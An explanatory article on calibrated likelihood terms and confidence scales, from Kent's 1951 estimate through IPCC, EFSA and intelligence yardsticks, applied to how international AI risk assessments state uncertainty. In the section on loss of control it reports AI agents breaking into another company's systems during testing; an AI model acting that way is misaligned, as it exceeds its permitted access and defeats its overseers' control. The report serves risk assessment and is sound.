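# Calibrated probability language and consensus assessment reports for frontier AI risk

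## What are calibrated likelihood terms and scientific assessment reports?

Governments often have to make decisions about a danger before anyone knows whether it will occur. When they ask experts how probable it is, the experts mostly answer with terms such as "likely", "unlikely" or "a serious possibility". These terms have no fixed numerical meaning in everyday English, so two officials can read "a serious possibility" in the same document, take it to mean quite different odds and make different plans. A calibrated likelihood term is a word or phrase defined in a report as a stated range of probability, so readers can look up what "likely" means. Such terms are best known from scientific assessment reports, in which appointed experts judge the state of the evidence on a question for decision-makers, without recommending policy. The most familiar of these reports concern climate change.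 Since 2023 governments have also set up two international assessments of artificial intelligence (AI).

### The 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia

The problem became famous because of a National Intelligence Estimate that US agencies issued in March 1951. It assessed whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Moscow, before the end of the year. The agencies admitted that they could not tell whether the Kremlin had decided to attack. Soviet leaders might expect the West to stay out, might expect it to back Yugoslavia and make the operation costly, or might be ready for general war in any case. The CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a briefing paper from later that year, records what the agencies concluded from military and propaganda preparations in the satellite states: "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility".

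Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, the group that presided over these documents, and later chaired it from 1952 to 1967, according to the CIA historians' foreword to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) recounts that a few days after the estimate went out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the Board had had in mind. Kent replied that his own figure was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who, like his colleagues, had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members, all of whom had agreed to the wording, for their figures. The lowest was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, a sixteenfold difference in odds, with the rest scattered between.

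The disagreement inside the Board shook Kent more than the misunderstanding outside it. About twenty specialists had worked on the text and the heads of the agencies had given it a final review, yet the difference had not come to light. It was also the twenty-ninth estimate to go through the same process. On 4 May, weeks after the planner had put his question to Kent, the agencies issued an update that repeated "serious possibility" unchanged. They wrote that further military preparations in the satellite states gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion. A reader could gather that the danger had grown, but not what probability the agencies had given it before or gave it now.

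Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, tried to fix the vocabulary. They first tried to attach odds to eleven phrases, but the distinctions were finer than the intelligence could support or any reader would notice. They then started again from the numbers, using a scale with five levels.

| Phrase | Central probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
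| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The ranges have gaps (no phrase covers 12% to 20%), but Kent wanted rough categories that everyone would use in the same way. He also spelled out the remaining chance that readers tend to miss. If analysts write that Castro will almost certainly not try to shoot down an American spy plane, they still mean there is a chance, perhaps 5%, that he will.

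Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible," without any adjective, for important matters whose odds they had no evidence to estimate. The word alone conveys no odds, since it is possible for any horse in a race to win, however poor its chances. He wanted to eliminate phrases like "serious possibility" because a writer can use them to suggest odds without committing to any.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted, and one objected that he was giving language a bogus precision by artificial definition. Their best argument was that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that these readers will not register the defined meaning however carefully the writer has chosen the word. Kent deplored this but accepted that it was true. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary, and CIA editors who later introduced his essay noted that his efforts to quantify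 such judgements did not prevail. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

### How an assessment differs from a review, a forecast and a scenario

Kent's estimates were group judgements written for people who had to act, and they rested partly on secret information. Scientific assessment reports are written for the same kind of reader but rely mainly on published research. They overlap with literature reviews, which may only summarise what researchers have published on a topic. Assessors must also judge how well the studies, taken together, support a finding, and identify where specialists disagree and what nobody yet knows. They are appointed to do this and follow rules for drafting and review.

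A forecast is a statement of how probable a future event is. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if some stated condition holds. A scenario is a coherent description of a possible future, usually without a probability. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of the United Nations, used all of these in its *Preliminary Report* when its members wrote about the economy:

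- They cite a survey in which economists' median expectation for growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) was about 1.2% a year by 2030. This is a forecast, here of a quantity.
- On the condition that AI advances rapidly, the median rose to between 1.9% and 2.0%, which is a conditional forecast.
- They also describe a scenario of full automation, in which output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. They give no probability for it.
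- Their own assessment is that science cannot yet say with confidence whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies.

A hurried reader can easily mistake the tenfold figure for a prediction. Kent's office had the same problem. When officials demanded an estimate that nobody could make, his analysts labelled the result "intelligence assumptions for planning" instead of an estimate. One such document contained tables showing how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of fissionable material among weapons that did not yet exist. The analysts printed a red warning over the tables in case somebody separated the numbers from the caveats.

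### The IPCC and the two AI assessments

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Governments are its members, volunteer experts write its reports, and government delegates approve each summary for policymakers sentence by sentence. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, describes how IPCC authors have developed a formal language over successive reports, with one scale for likelihood and another for confidence.

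The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writing team has full discretion over the content. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026 and synthesises evidence without making specific policy recommendations.

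The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Their mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The Panel produced its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 within about three months of first meeting, and presents it as a broad consensus in which no member has to endorse every point. It plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027.

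### Likelihood, confidence and calibration

Suppose someone has tossed a coin 10,000 times and counted 5,000 heads. A second coin may be bent, and nobody has ever tossed it. A sensible person would say that the probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins.

Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, and it is the same for both coins. Confidence is how well supported the judgement is, and it is much higher for the well-tested coin. New evidence therefore changes the two estimates by different amounts. Suppose each coin now comes up heads ten times in a row. If every possible bias seemed equally plausible before anyone tossed the coin, then after *h* heads in *n* tosses the probability of heads on the next toss is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the well-tested coin this gives 5,011/10,012, or 50.05%, almost the same as before. For the coin from the drawer it gives 11/12, or about 92%,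 so a government that had based a policy on the original 50% estimate for that coin would have to redo the policy after ten tosses.

In IPCC practice, authors base confidence on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how far experts agree about it. High confidence does not mean high probability. For example, anyone at Kent's racecourse could be highly confident that the three-legged horse was very unlikely to win. Kent had only one scale, and his essay treats strength of evidence and probability as one quantity when it says that circumstantial evidence that an airfield is military "makes the case, say, 90 percent of the way". His rule for "possible" partly serves as a confidence level, since it marks the cases where the evidence does not justify any odds.

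Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. It is a property of a series of judgements, not of a single one. Suppose a forecaster tosses each of a thousand untested coins once and says "50%" before every toss. The forecaster is well calibrated at that level if about 500 come up heads, even with low confidence about any particular coin, and badly calibrated if 700 do. The Soviet bloc did not invade Yugoslavia in 1951, but that does not show that the Board member who put the odds at 80 to 20 in favor of an invasion was wrong, because one in five events with such odds should fail to happen.

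Authors use "calibrated language" when they keep to the defined meanings of their likelihood terms and confidence levels. They can do this perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if the things they call "likely" happen only a third of the time. A shared definition would have shown the members of Kent's Board that they disagreed, but not who was right.

### Frontier AI and the risks in question

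Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Bengio and colleagues sort its risks into three groups. Malicious use covers people who use AI for fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or making biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from fabricated information and faulty code to loss of control. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment and include disruption of labour markets and people becoming less able to make their own informed choices. The UN AI Panel covers a wider range of topics, including human rights, the environment and children's safety, but its founding resolution excludes military uses.

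Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A likelihood term conveys only the probability, and only if readers know exactly which event it refers to. This can be hard to establish for an event such as loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a broader definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its announcement of a brief on AI agents that broke into another company's systems during testing at OpenAI. There, loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. If engineers failed for a weekend to stop such a system and then succeeded, the episode could fit the Panel's definition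 but not Bengio and colleagues'. Two experts using different definitions could therefore give very different probabilities for "loss of control" even if they agreed on how likely every specific outcome was.

Climate scientists developed their defined terms for a subject with long records, largely open data and years between reports. Assessors of frontier AI have much less of each. The systems change within months, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, as the UN AI Panel points out. The most serious harms have not happened, so nobody can count how often they occur. Kent's remedy worked best where analysts already had odds in mind and only needed a common way to express them. It is unclear whether experts on frontier AI have such odds to give. It is also unclear whether defined words and consensus procedures would help governments act on the experts'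 judgements or would only make guesses seem more reliable than they are.

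## How do the standard scales turn evidence into words?

On Kent's scale, "probable" meant about 75%, whether the estimate rested on a hundred reports or on two. IPCC authors rate likelihood and confidence on separate scales. They make thousands of these judgements for each report, in fields as different as atmospheric physics and economics, so they need common instructions. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the instructions used for the two most recent full reports.

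### From evidence to confidence to likelihood

Before judging any findings, each chapter team agrees on how it will reach a collective view, and on which topics it may have to report a range of views instead. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on an opinion and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to the figures in earlier reports. They suggest that all the authors write down their own judgements before the discussion begins. The members of Kent's Board agreed on the wording first and only later discovered how far apart their judgements were.

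The team then considers the type (observations, theory, models or expert judgement), amount, quality and consistency of the evidence for a finding, and summarizes the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust". Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good work point the same way. Next the team rates the degree of agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". It also writes a "traceable account" in the chapter to explain how it weighed the evidence and agreement.

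From these two ratings the authors choose one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence should rise with evidence and with agreement, but there is no formula, and two teams may assign different levels to the same combination. If evidence is limited and agreement low, the authors should report only the two ratings and give no confidence level. If evidence is robust or agreement is high, they should give a confidence level or a probability where they can, and if both are true, they should always give one or the other. Mastrandrea and colleagues offer no rule for the cases in between, such as medium evidence with medium agreement. They ask authors to reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for areas of major concern and to explain why they are presenting such a finding.

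How far the authors can go beyond confidence depends on what they know about the quantity in question.

| What the authors can establish | What they report |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or nobody understands well what drives it | Evidence and agreement only |
| Whether it rises or falls, but not by how much | Confidence, where possible |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence, where possible |
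| A range for its value | A likelihood for the range where possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood, which should have high or very high confidence behind it |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, again with high or very high confidence |

Authors who get as far as a probability can express it with these terms:

| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
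|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Writers may also use three terms from the IPCC's fourth report where these fit better: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 97% is likely, very likely and extremely likely. Authors should choose the most informative wording, so a reader who sees "likely" can usually infer that the team could not support "very likely", although the definition alone doesn't imply this. The boundaries are also "fuzzy", as Mastrandrea and colleagues put it, so the difference between 65% and 67% matters little.

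"About as likely as not" is a claim about probability, not a way to admit ignorance. An IPCC author could use it for a well-tested coin but should report limited evidence for a coin that nobody has tossed.

Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer numbers to words. If authors know enough to write "90–95%", they should write that instead of a term from the table. They should also describe the tails, the improbable outcomes at either end of a range, because a small chance of something very harmful can matter more to a government than the central estimate. When the evidence is overwhelming, they can state a finding as fact.

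When one finding depends on another, the authors should judge each link in the chain separately. Suppose a cause is "likely", and its effect is "likely" if the cause occurs. The probability of both could be as low as 0.66 × 0.66, or about 44%. A team that called the whole chain "likely" could therefore be overstating the probability, even though it had used the word correctly for each link.

### One finding from start to finish

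The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report (2013) states that 1983–2012 was "very likely" the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere in the last 800 years (high confidence) and "likely" the warmest in the last 1,400 years (medium confidence). The climate scientist Judith Curry (2014) quotes this finding on her blog.

The statement names a region, a period and a comparison, so it is specific enough to judge as true or false. The evidence is of mixed type, because thermometers cover only the most recent part of the record and researchers reconstruct earlier temperatures from natural archives such as tree rings and ice cores. The amount of evidence shrinks further back in time, since fewer of these archives reach back 1,400 years than 800. The authors also have to judge how good each reconstruction is and whether the reconstructions agree.

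They assigned high confidence for the shorter period and medium confidence for the longer one, then assessed likelihood. "Very likely" leaves a chance of up to 10% that some earlier 30-year period in the last 800 years was warmer, while "likely" leaves a chance of up to about a third for the last 1,400 years.

The first half of the finding goes beyond what the instructions require, because authors who state a likelihood do not have to mention their confidence if it is high. The second half is harder to reconcile with the instructions, because a likelihood for an event should rest on high or very high confidence, and here confidence was only medium. Such exceptions were not limited to the 2013 report, which came soon after the rules were introduced. TU Delft's *How to quantify uncertainty?*, a lesson from an online course, reproduces a 2019 IPCC text saying that likelihood terms are "normally"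 applied only to findings with high or very high confidence. This wording leaves room for exceptions, which readers have to interpret for themselves.

### How the IPCC came to have two scales

In the IPCC's first report, in 1990, only Working Group I, which covers the physical science of climate, used special language for uncertainty. It wrote the sort of probability statements familiar to climate modelers. In the second report, Working Group II, which covers impacts and adaptation, added verbal confidence statements to its summaries.

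Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider made the first attempt at a common standard in 2000, for the third report. They proposed a numerical confidence scale, along with words for the state of the evidence and the level of agreement. Because the scale used numbers, it still partly mixed up confidence with probability, as Kent had. According to *Uncertainty*, only Working Groups I and II took up the advice, and each chapter team adapted it to its own literature. This made sense to the scholars but did not help readers compare chapters.

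For the fourth report, in 2007, all three groups used calibrated language, but each could choose the approach that suited its field. Working Group III, which studies how to limit climate change, used a scale of evidence and agreement and no probabilities. A reader who moved from one volume to the next therefore had to learn a new vocabulary. The fourth report also left the rapid flow of ice from the polar ice sheets out of its assessment, although it noted the omission. Anyone who planned sea defences using only the assessed range of sea-level rise would have missed one of the most dangerous possibilities.

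The InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in 2010, after the fourth report had brought it both praise and scandal. The reviewers compared the three approaches and recommended that all the working groups use Working Group III's. Ratings of evidence and agreement show what a judgement rests on, but not how probable the authors think an outcome is. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore built their scheme in layers, with evidence and agreement at the bottom, confidence above them, and likelihood on top where the material allows it.

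The IPCC kept this scheme unchanged for its sixth report. It does not seem to have issued new uncertainty guidance for the seventh, although it has already invited experts to review Working Group I's first draft between 10 August and 2 October (IPCC, 2026). Unless new guidance appears, the 2010 rules will cover three rounds of reports.

Authors have used the terms more and more, which puts some kinds of research at a disadvantage. A "key finding" in an IPCC report has to carry a confidence level or a likelihood. Critics cited in *Uncertainty* point out that research that is hard to rate in either way, such as an anthropologist's study of how one community copes with drought, is less likely to become a key finding.

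### The same word on other scales

Intelligence agencies returned to Kent's problem after a much larger failure than the Yugoslavia estimate, the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. Researchers at the National Intelligence University count it among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 the US Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence analysts express uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, put this into a directive, ICD 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to choose from seven bands of likelihood. They may also give a confidence level, but never in the same sentence as a likelihood. The IPCC's sentence about the last 1,400 years would break this rule because it gives both.

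British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). They use words instead of figures because figures could make judgements look more precise than they are. They also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, the rigour of the analysis, and the subject's complexity and volatility. The IPCC's scale has no separate heading for volatility, which would matter a lot in any judgement about frontier AI.

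The Scientific Committee of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) started with the IPCC's scale, which EFSA's experts used in an opinion on bisphenol A, a chemical found in some plastics. The committee changed the scale after trials. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) keeps most of the IPCC's words but gives them ranges that do not overlap. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a companion document, explains that this is because experts can sometimes put both an upper and a lower bound on a probability. The IPCC's scale has no word for "at least 66% but no more than 90%".

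| EFSA | ODNI (ICD 203) | UK government |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% |
| Extremely likely: 95–99% | – | – |
| Very likely: 90–95% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Likely: 66–90% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% |
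| Unlikely: 10–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| Very unlikely: 5–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Extremely unlikely: 1–5% | – | – |
| Almost impossible: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to 5% |

A team that puts an event at 60% would call it "likely" in Washington and London. IPCC authors and EFSA experts would have to write "about as likely as not", or "more likely than not" if they chose one of the extra terms. On NATO's scale, which *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* sets beside those of the IPCC and EFSA, "likely" covers 60–90%, so the event would only just qualify. In the table that teachers of the TU Delft course have used when asking experts about the probability of failures, "likely" means 90%.

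The scales differ more at 40%. An American analyst would call the event "unlikely", a British one would call it a "realistic possibility" and an IPCC author would say "about as likely as not". A minister who read all three might think the experts disagreed, even though all three meant 40%. The British phrase also closely resembles the "serious possibility" of the Yugoslavia estimate, though the UK government has given the British phrase a fixed meaning.

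The British bands have gaps between them, much as Kent's did. The figures are approximate, and analysts who think in steps of five points will seldom notice most of the gaps. But a judgement of exactly 50%, which is common, has no term, because "realistic possibility" stops just below 50% and "likely" begins at about 55%.

EFSA's scale depends least on its vocabulary, because experts choose a probability range first and then look up the matching word, which must always appear with its range. EFSA also tells assessors to put the number first, as in "66–90% certain (likely)", because readers then understand it more consistently. Experts may combine ranges from the table or use one that isn't in it. If they are very unsure, they can start from 0–100% and rule out any values they don't find credible. If they can't rule out any, they report that the question is inconclusive.

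EFSA's scheme also has no separate confidence level. Experts try to put all their doubts into the probability itself, so weak evidence gives a wider range. They record any doubts they cannot express this way in a written list, with the assumptions they made about them. They are not allowed to describe anything on the list as "minor" or "unlikely to matter", because the committee reasons that experts who know enough to say so could include the doubt in the probability.

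### What does "likely, medium confidence" mean?

A government deciding whether to pay for protection against an outcome that experts call "likely (medium confidence)" could read that phrase in at least three ways, which can lead to different decisions. It could take the probability to be at least 66% and ignore the confidence rating. It could lower the probability because the experts are unsure of it, although the IPCC's definitions include no rule for how much. Or it could keep the figure and treat the confidence rating as a warning that the figure may soon change, which is close to how the UK government explains its own confidence ratings.

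Authors have not been consistent about it either. Mach and colleagues made the most thorough study of the terms in the fifth report and found that teams had handled the relationship between confidence and likelihood in a range of ways, often without making clear which. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, in *Combining Probability with Qualitative Degree-of-Certainty Metrics in Assessment* (2018), show that the trouble goes deeper than habits of writing. Their example is the fifth report's assessment of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC's authors made these judgements, among others:

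- Climate sensitivity is likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C (high confidence).
- It is very unlikely to be greater than 6°C (medium confidence).

Researchers know more about moderate values than about extreme ones, so lower confidence for the extremes seems sensible. But if there is at least a 66% chance that the value lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, at most about a third is left for all other values, so a value above 6°C is at most "unlikely". This conclusion should have the same high confidence as the statement it follows from. The same outcome is then "very unlikely" with medium confidence and "unlikely" with high confidence. If a confidence level describes how much scientists know about values above 6°C, it cannot be both medium and high.

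Helgeson and colleagues answer that confidence should describe the probability statement, not the outcome. Experts can then be more confident in a vague statement than in a precise one about the same thing, just as a witness may be surer that a car was travelling at between 30 and 60 miles an hour than that it was travelling at between 40 and 45. The two statements about 6°C are therefore compatible. A government can learn from them that there is good evidence for a probability below one in ten, and stronger evidence that it is no more than one in three.

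They formalize this with nested sets. Researchers produce many probability distributions for climate sensitivity, using different data and assumptions, and the authors sort them by plausibility. Suppose the two most plausible distributions give a 0% and a 9% chance that sensitivity exceeds 6°C. Three somewhat less plausible ones give 5%, 18% and 30%, and a sixth, which is barely credible, gives 45%.

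| Distributions included | Confidence level | Chance of exceeding 6°C | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two most plausible | Medium | 0–9% | Very unlikely |
| The five most plausible | High | 0–30% | Unlikely |
| All six | Very high | 0–45% | None that fits |

Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so the range can only stay the same or widen as confidence rises. Findings are consistent if some arrangement of nested sets could have produced all of them, and authors can use this test to check their own report. A confidence level means little without its range, because anyone can have very high confidence that a probability lies between 0% and 100%.

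The choice of confidence level can change a decision. For example, suppose warming above 6°C would cause £100 million of damage to a port, and strengthening the port now would cost £15 million. With the medium-confidence range, the expected damage is at most £9 million, so the work isn't worth its cost. With the high-confidence range, the expected damage could be as much as £30 million, and a cautious government would go ahead. The choice of range is up to the government, which might accept medium confidence for a decision it can easily reverse and insist on high confidence where a mistake would be permanent.

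This conflicts with the 2010 guidance, in which authors settle on confidence first and likelihood afterwards. They therefore assign confidence to the outcome before anyone has named a probability, so they have nothing to trade it against. Mach and colleagues had suggested a simpler repair, reporting only the likelihood wherever there is one. Helgeson and colleagues object that this would throw away useful information. For example, the IPCC gave the same likely range for climate sensitivity in its first three reports and again in its fifth, while the research behind it grew for more than twenty years, and only a confidence level can show that growth.

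In *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* (2025), Margherita Harris rejects the proposal. She asks what the probabilities in the sets represent. If they are estimates of an objective chance, like the bias of a coin, then confidence is the authors' degree of belief that the correct distribution is somewhere in the set. This is coherent, but it does not fit climate sensitivity, which has one true value that nobody knows. Published distributions differ mainly because of gaps in knowledge and researchers' assumptions, rather than chance in nature.

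The probabilities might instead be degrees of belief that the evidence permits. Harris argues that, on this reading, the authors mostly lack the distributions they would need. Very few studies combine all the lines of evidence into one distribution, even for climate sensitivity, which researchers have studied in this way for longer than almost any other climate variable. Even if the authors had a full set of such distributions, they would have no accepted rule for ranking one set of starting assumptions above another. Confidence also could not measure the weight of evidence, as Helgeson and colleagues intend, because every distribution in every set would rest on the same evidence.

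Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, reply that Harris misread them and that they never required authors to sort distributions one by one, although they note that IPCC authors used a version of that procedure in the sixth report. They blame the resistance to trading precision for confidence on "overzealous Bayesianism", by which they mean too strict an insistence that experts reason from exact probabilities.

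Their reply answers the practical objection better than the one about ranking. Authors can check whether their statements are consistent without first collecting every possible distribution, and the climate sensitivity example shows that this check is useful. But the nested sets only record which distributions the authors find more plausible, not why, so two teams with the same evidence could still attach "medium confidence" to different ranges. Bradley and colleagues had accepted in earlier work that the IPCC would need a common standard for confidence levels across teams, and Harris doubts that anyone can construct one.

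Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the likelihood terms in IPCC reports express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, according to some method that produces scores from 0 to 1. If that is right, "likely" need not reflect anyone's betting odds, and a government would be misusing the term if it multiplied the associated probability by the cost of a disaster to calculate an expected loss.

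The IPCC has not adopted any of these interpretations. A reader who finds "likely (medium confidence)" in one of its reports can look up the probability range and check the traceable account to see why confidence is only medium. The reader must still decide how to combine the range with the confidence level. EFSA avoids this problem by using a single scale, which also makes its results easy to combine. If there is less than a 10% chance that a food contains more than a certain concentration of a chemical, and less than a 5% chance that people eat more than a certain amount of that food, then the chance that their intake exceeds the product of the two limits is below 15%. "Medium" and "high" confidence can't be added in this way. However, EFSA's approach requires experts to put numbers on doubts that IPCC authors can leave in words.

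## How do current reports on AI risk state their uncertainty?

The summaries of the two international AI assessments express uncertainty in ordinary English. They call outcomes "plausible", report that experts disagree, or state what is not yet known, and they rarely say how probable a danger is. British intelligence assessments on AI and cyber attacks from the same years grade most of their judgements on the UK government's probability yardstick.

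### "Debated among researchers"

The *International AI Safety Report* began with an interim version in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) listed several risks that could emerge as AI improves, including large-scale disruption of labour markets, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and society losing control of AI. It described the likelihood of these scenarios as "debated among researchers".

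A government can learn from this that researchers don't agree on a figure, but not how far apart their estimates are. The disagreement hardly matters for policy if some put the chance of an attack at 4% and others at 6%, but it matters a great deal if the estimates run from 1% to 90%.

The contributors' statement about the pace of progress is harder to interpret. They wrote that some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". "Possible or likely" covers almost any probability from just above zero to near certainty. An expert who gives a slowdown an 80% chance and extremely rapid progress a 5% chance could belong to both groups, so some of the experts described as disagreeing might hold the same view.

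Bengio attributes the differences to researchers' expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well those measures will work and how fast AI will improve. This suggests which conditions a forecast would have to specify. For example, two researchers might agree about the danger if safeguards stay weak and disagree only about whether governments will require stronger ones.

When experts give numbers, it is possible to test whether they disagree because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. In the survey on productivity growth that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites, most of the disagreement remained when respondents all assumed the same pace of progress, because they disagreed about how labour markets would absorb AI. Different expectations about AI progress therefore explain little of the dispute, at least for growth. The survey could not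 have shown this if respondents had only said that growth was "debated".

### "Plausible" and "could not rule out"

The first full edition followed in January 2025. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright to focus on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and are especially uncertain. They write that governments started the series because a clear understanding would let institutions respond in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks. That purpose seems to call for some statement of how likely the risks are.

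Their outlook to 2030 calls it "plausible" that progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. These three outcomes cover nearly every possibility, so readers could accept the statement whether they put the chances, in that order, at 90%, 8% and 2% or at 5%, 15% and 80%.

Perhaps no better answer was available, since Bengio and colleagues also say that the pace of progress is hard to predict. The IPCC, too, instructs its authors not to state a likelihood that the evidence can't support, but it requires them to rate the evidence and the agreement instead, so readers can see why no likelihood is given. Kent wanted a single word, "possible", to mark the cases where analysts had no basis for odds. "Plausible" could serve the same purpose if Bengio and colleagues defined it that way, but they don't define it in the summary.

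On biological weapons, they report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Whether a company can rule this out depends on the precision of its tests as well as on the model. Suppose novices with access to a model complete 10 percentage points more of the steps in a laboratory task than novices without it, give or take 15 points. The true effect could be as high as 25 points, so a company that counts 20 points as meaningful help can't rule it out. With four times as many volunteers, the margin of error would halve to 7.5 points. If the result were otherwise the same, the effect would be at most 17.5 points, and the company could rule out meaningful help from the same model.

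"Could not rule out" can still be a sensible reason to act. If safeguards are cheap and the possible harm is enormous, a company does not need to know whether the probability of harm is 2% or 40% before adding them. The phrase is much less useful to a government considering an expensive measure, such as banning the release of a whole class of models, because the measure might be justified at 40% but not at 2%.

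Bengio and colleagues are more exact about the present. They write that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They also write that the share of people using AI is "likely" below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Leaving "likely" undefined does little harm here, because readers could check the figure against a survey.

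Some of the reports' plain statements about evidence also work well without a scale. For example, they state that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on the frequency and severity of these harms remain limited. This is more informative than "medium evidence" because it tells the reader that the harms are real but poorly measured.

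The 2026 edition also contains more numerical forecasts. In his foreword, Bengio explains that the writers drew on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that collects probability estimates from experts and experienced forecasters, to present more specific scenarios and forecasts. These figures can be more informative than "plausible", but they come from outside the writing team. IPCC authors use "likely" to give their own collective judgement after weighing the evidence, whereas a survey result shows what the respondents thought, and readers still need to know whether the assessors find it credible. The edition's disclaimer says that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual writer, which makes it harder to know whose probability a reader would be relying on.

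### What the UN AI Panel does not know

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not define likelihood terms or confidence levels in its *Preliminary Report*, but it gives examples of areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions".

| Area | What is missing, according to the Panel |
|---|---|
| Productivity | Agreement among forecasters, who make different assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work |
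| Labour markets | A clear picture of the effects, including whether new jobs will be good and widely available |
| Chemical and biological attacks by non-state groups | The extent of the risk, and the conditions in which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic |
| Environment | Standard measurement and reporting over the full life cycle of AI |
| Global supply chain | A better understanding of its full effects, from mining to disposal |
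| Governance measures | Good evidence of how well they work in practice |
| Individuals and societies | Knowledge of cumulative effects, since existing studies give only snapshots |

An IPCC team would probably distinguish between these gaps. The main problem with productivity forecasts is low agreement, because economists have published many that contradict each other. The problem with governance measures is limited evidence. The gaps also differ in how quickly anyone could close them. Companies could supply much of the missing environmental data by reporting their energy and water use in a standard form, but researchers may have to wait years to observe how AI changes a society.

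The finding on weapons would be one of the easiest to put into calibrated language. The Panel's members write that studies show AI progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The IPCC's instructions recommend a confidence level for cases like this, where the direction of a change is known but its size is not. If the members wrote "AI lowers the expertise threshold (medium confidence)", governments would know how firmly they hold the view, and the members would not have to invent a probability.

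Loss of control is not on the list, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mostly discusses it in comparative terms. The Panel says the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and that AI developers' growing use of AI to write their code "increases the likelihood" of it. Readers can't tell whether the likelihood has gone from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. The May 1951 update on Yugoslavia by US agencies had the same problem.

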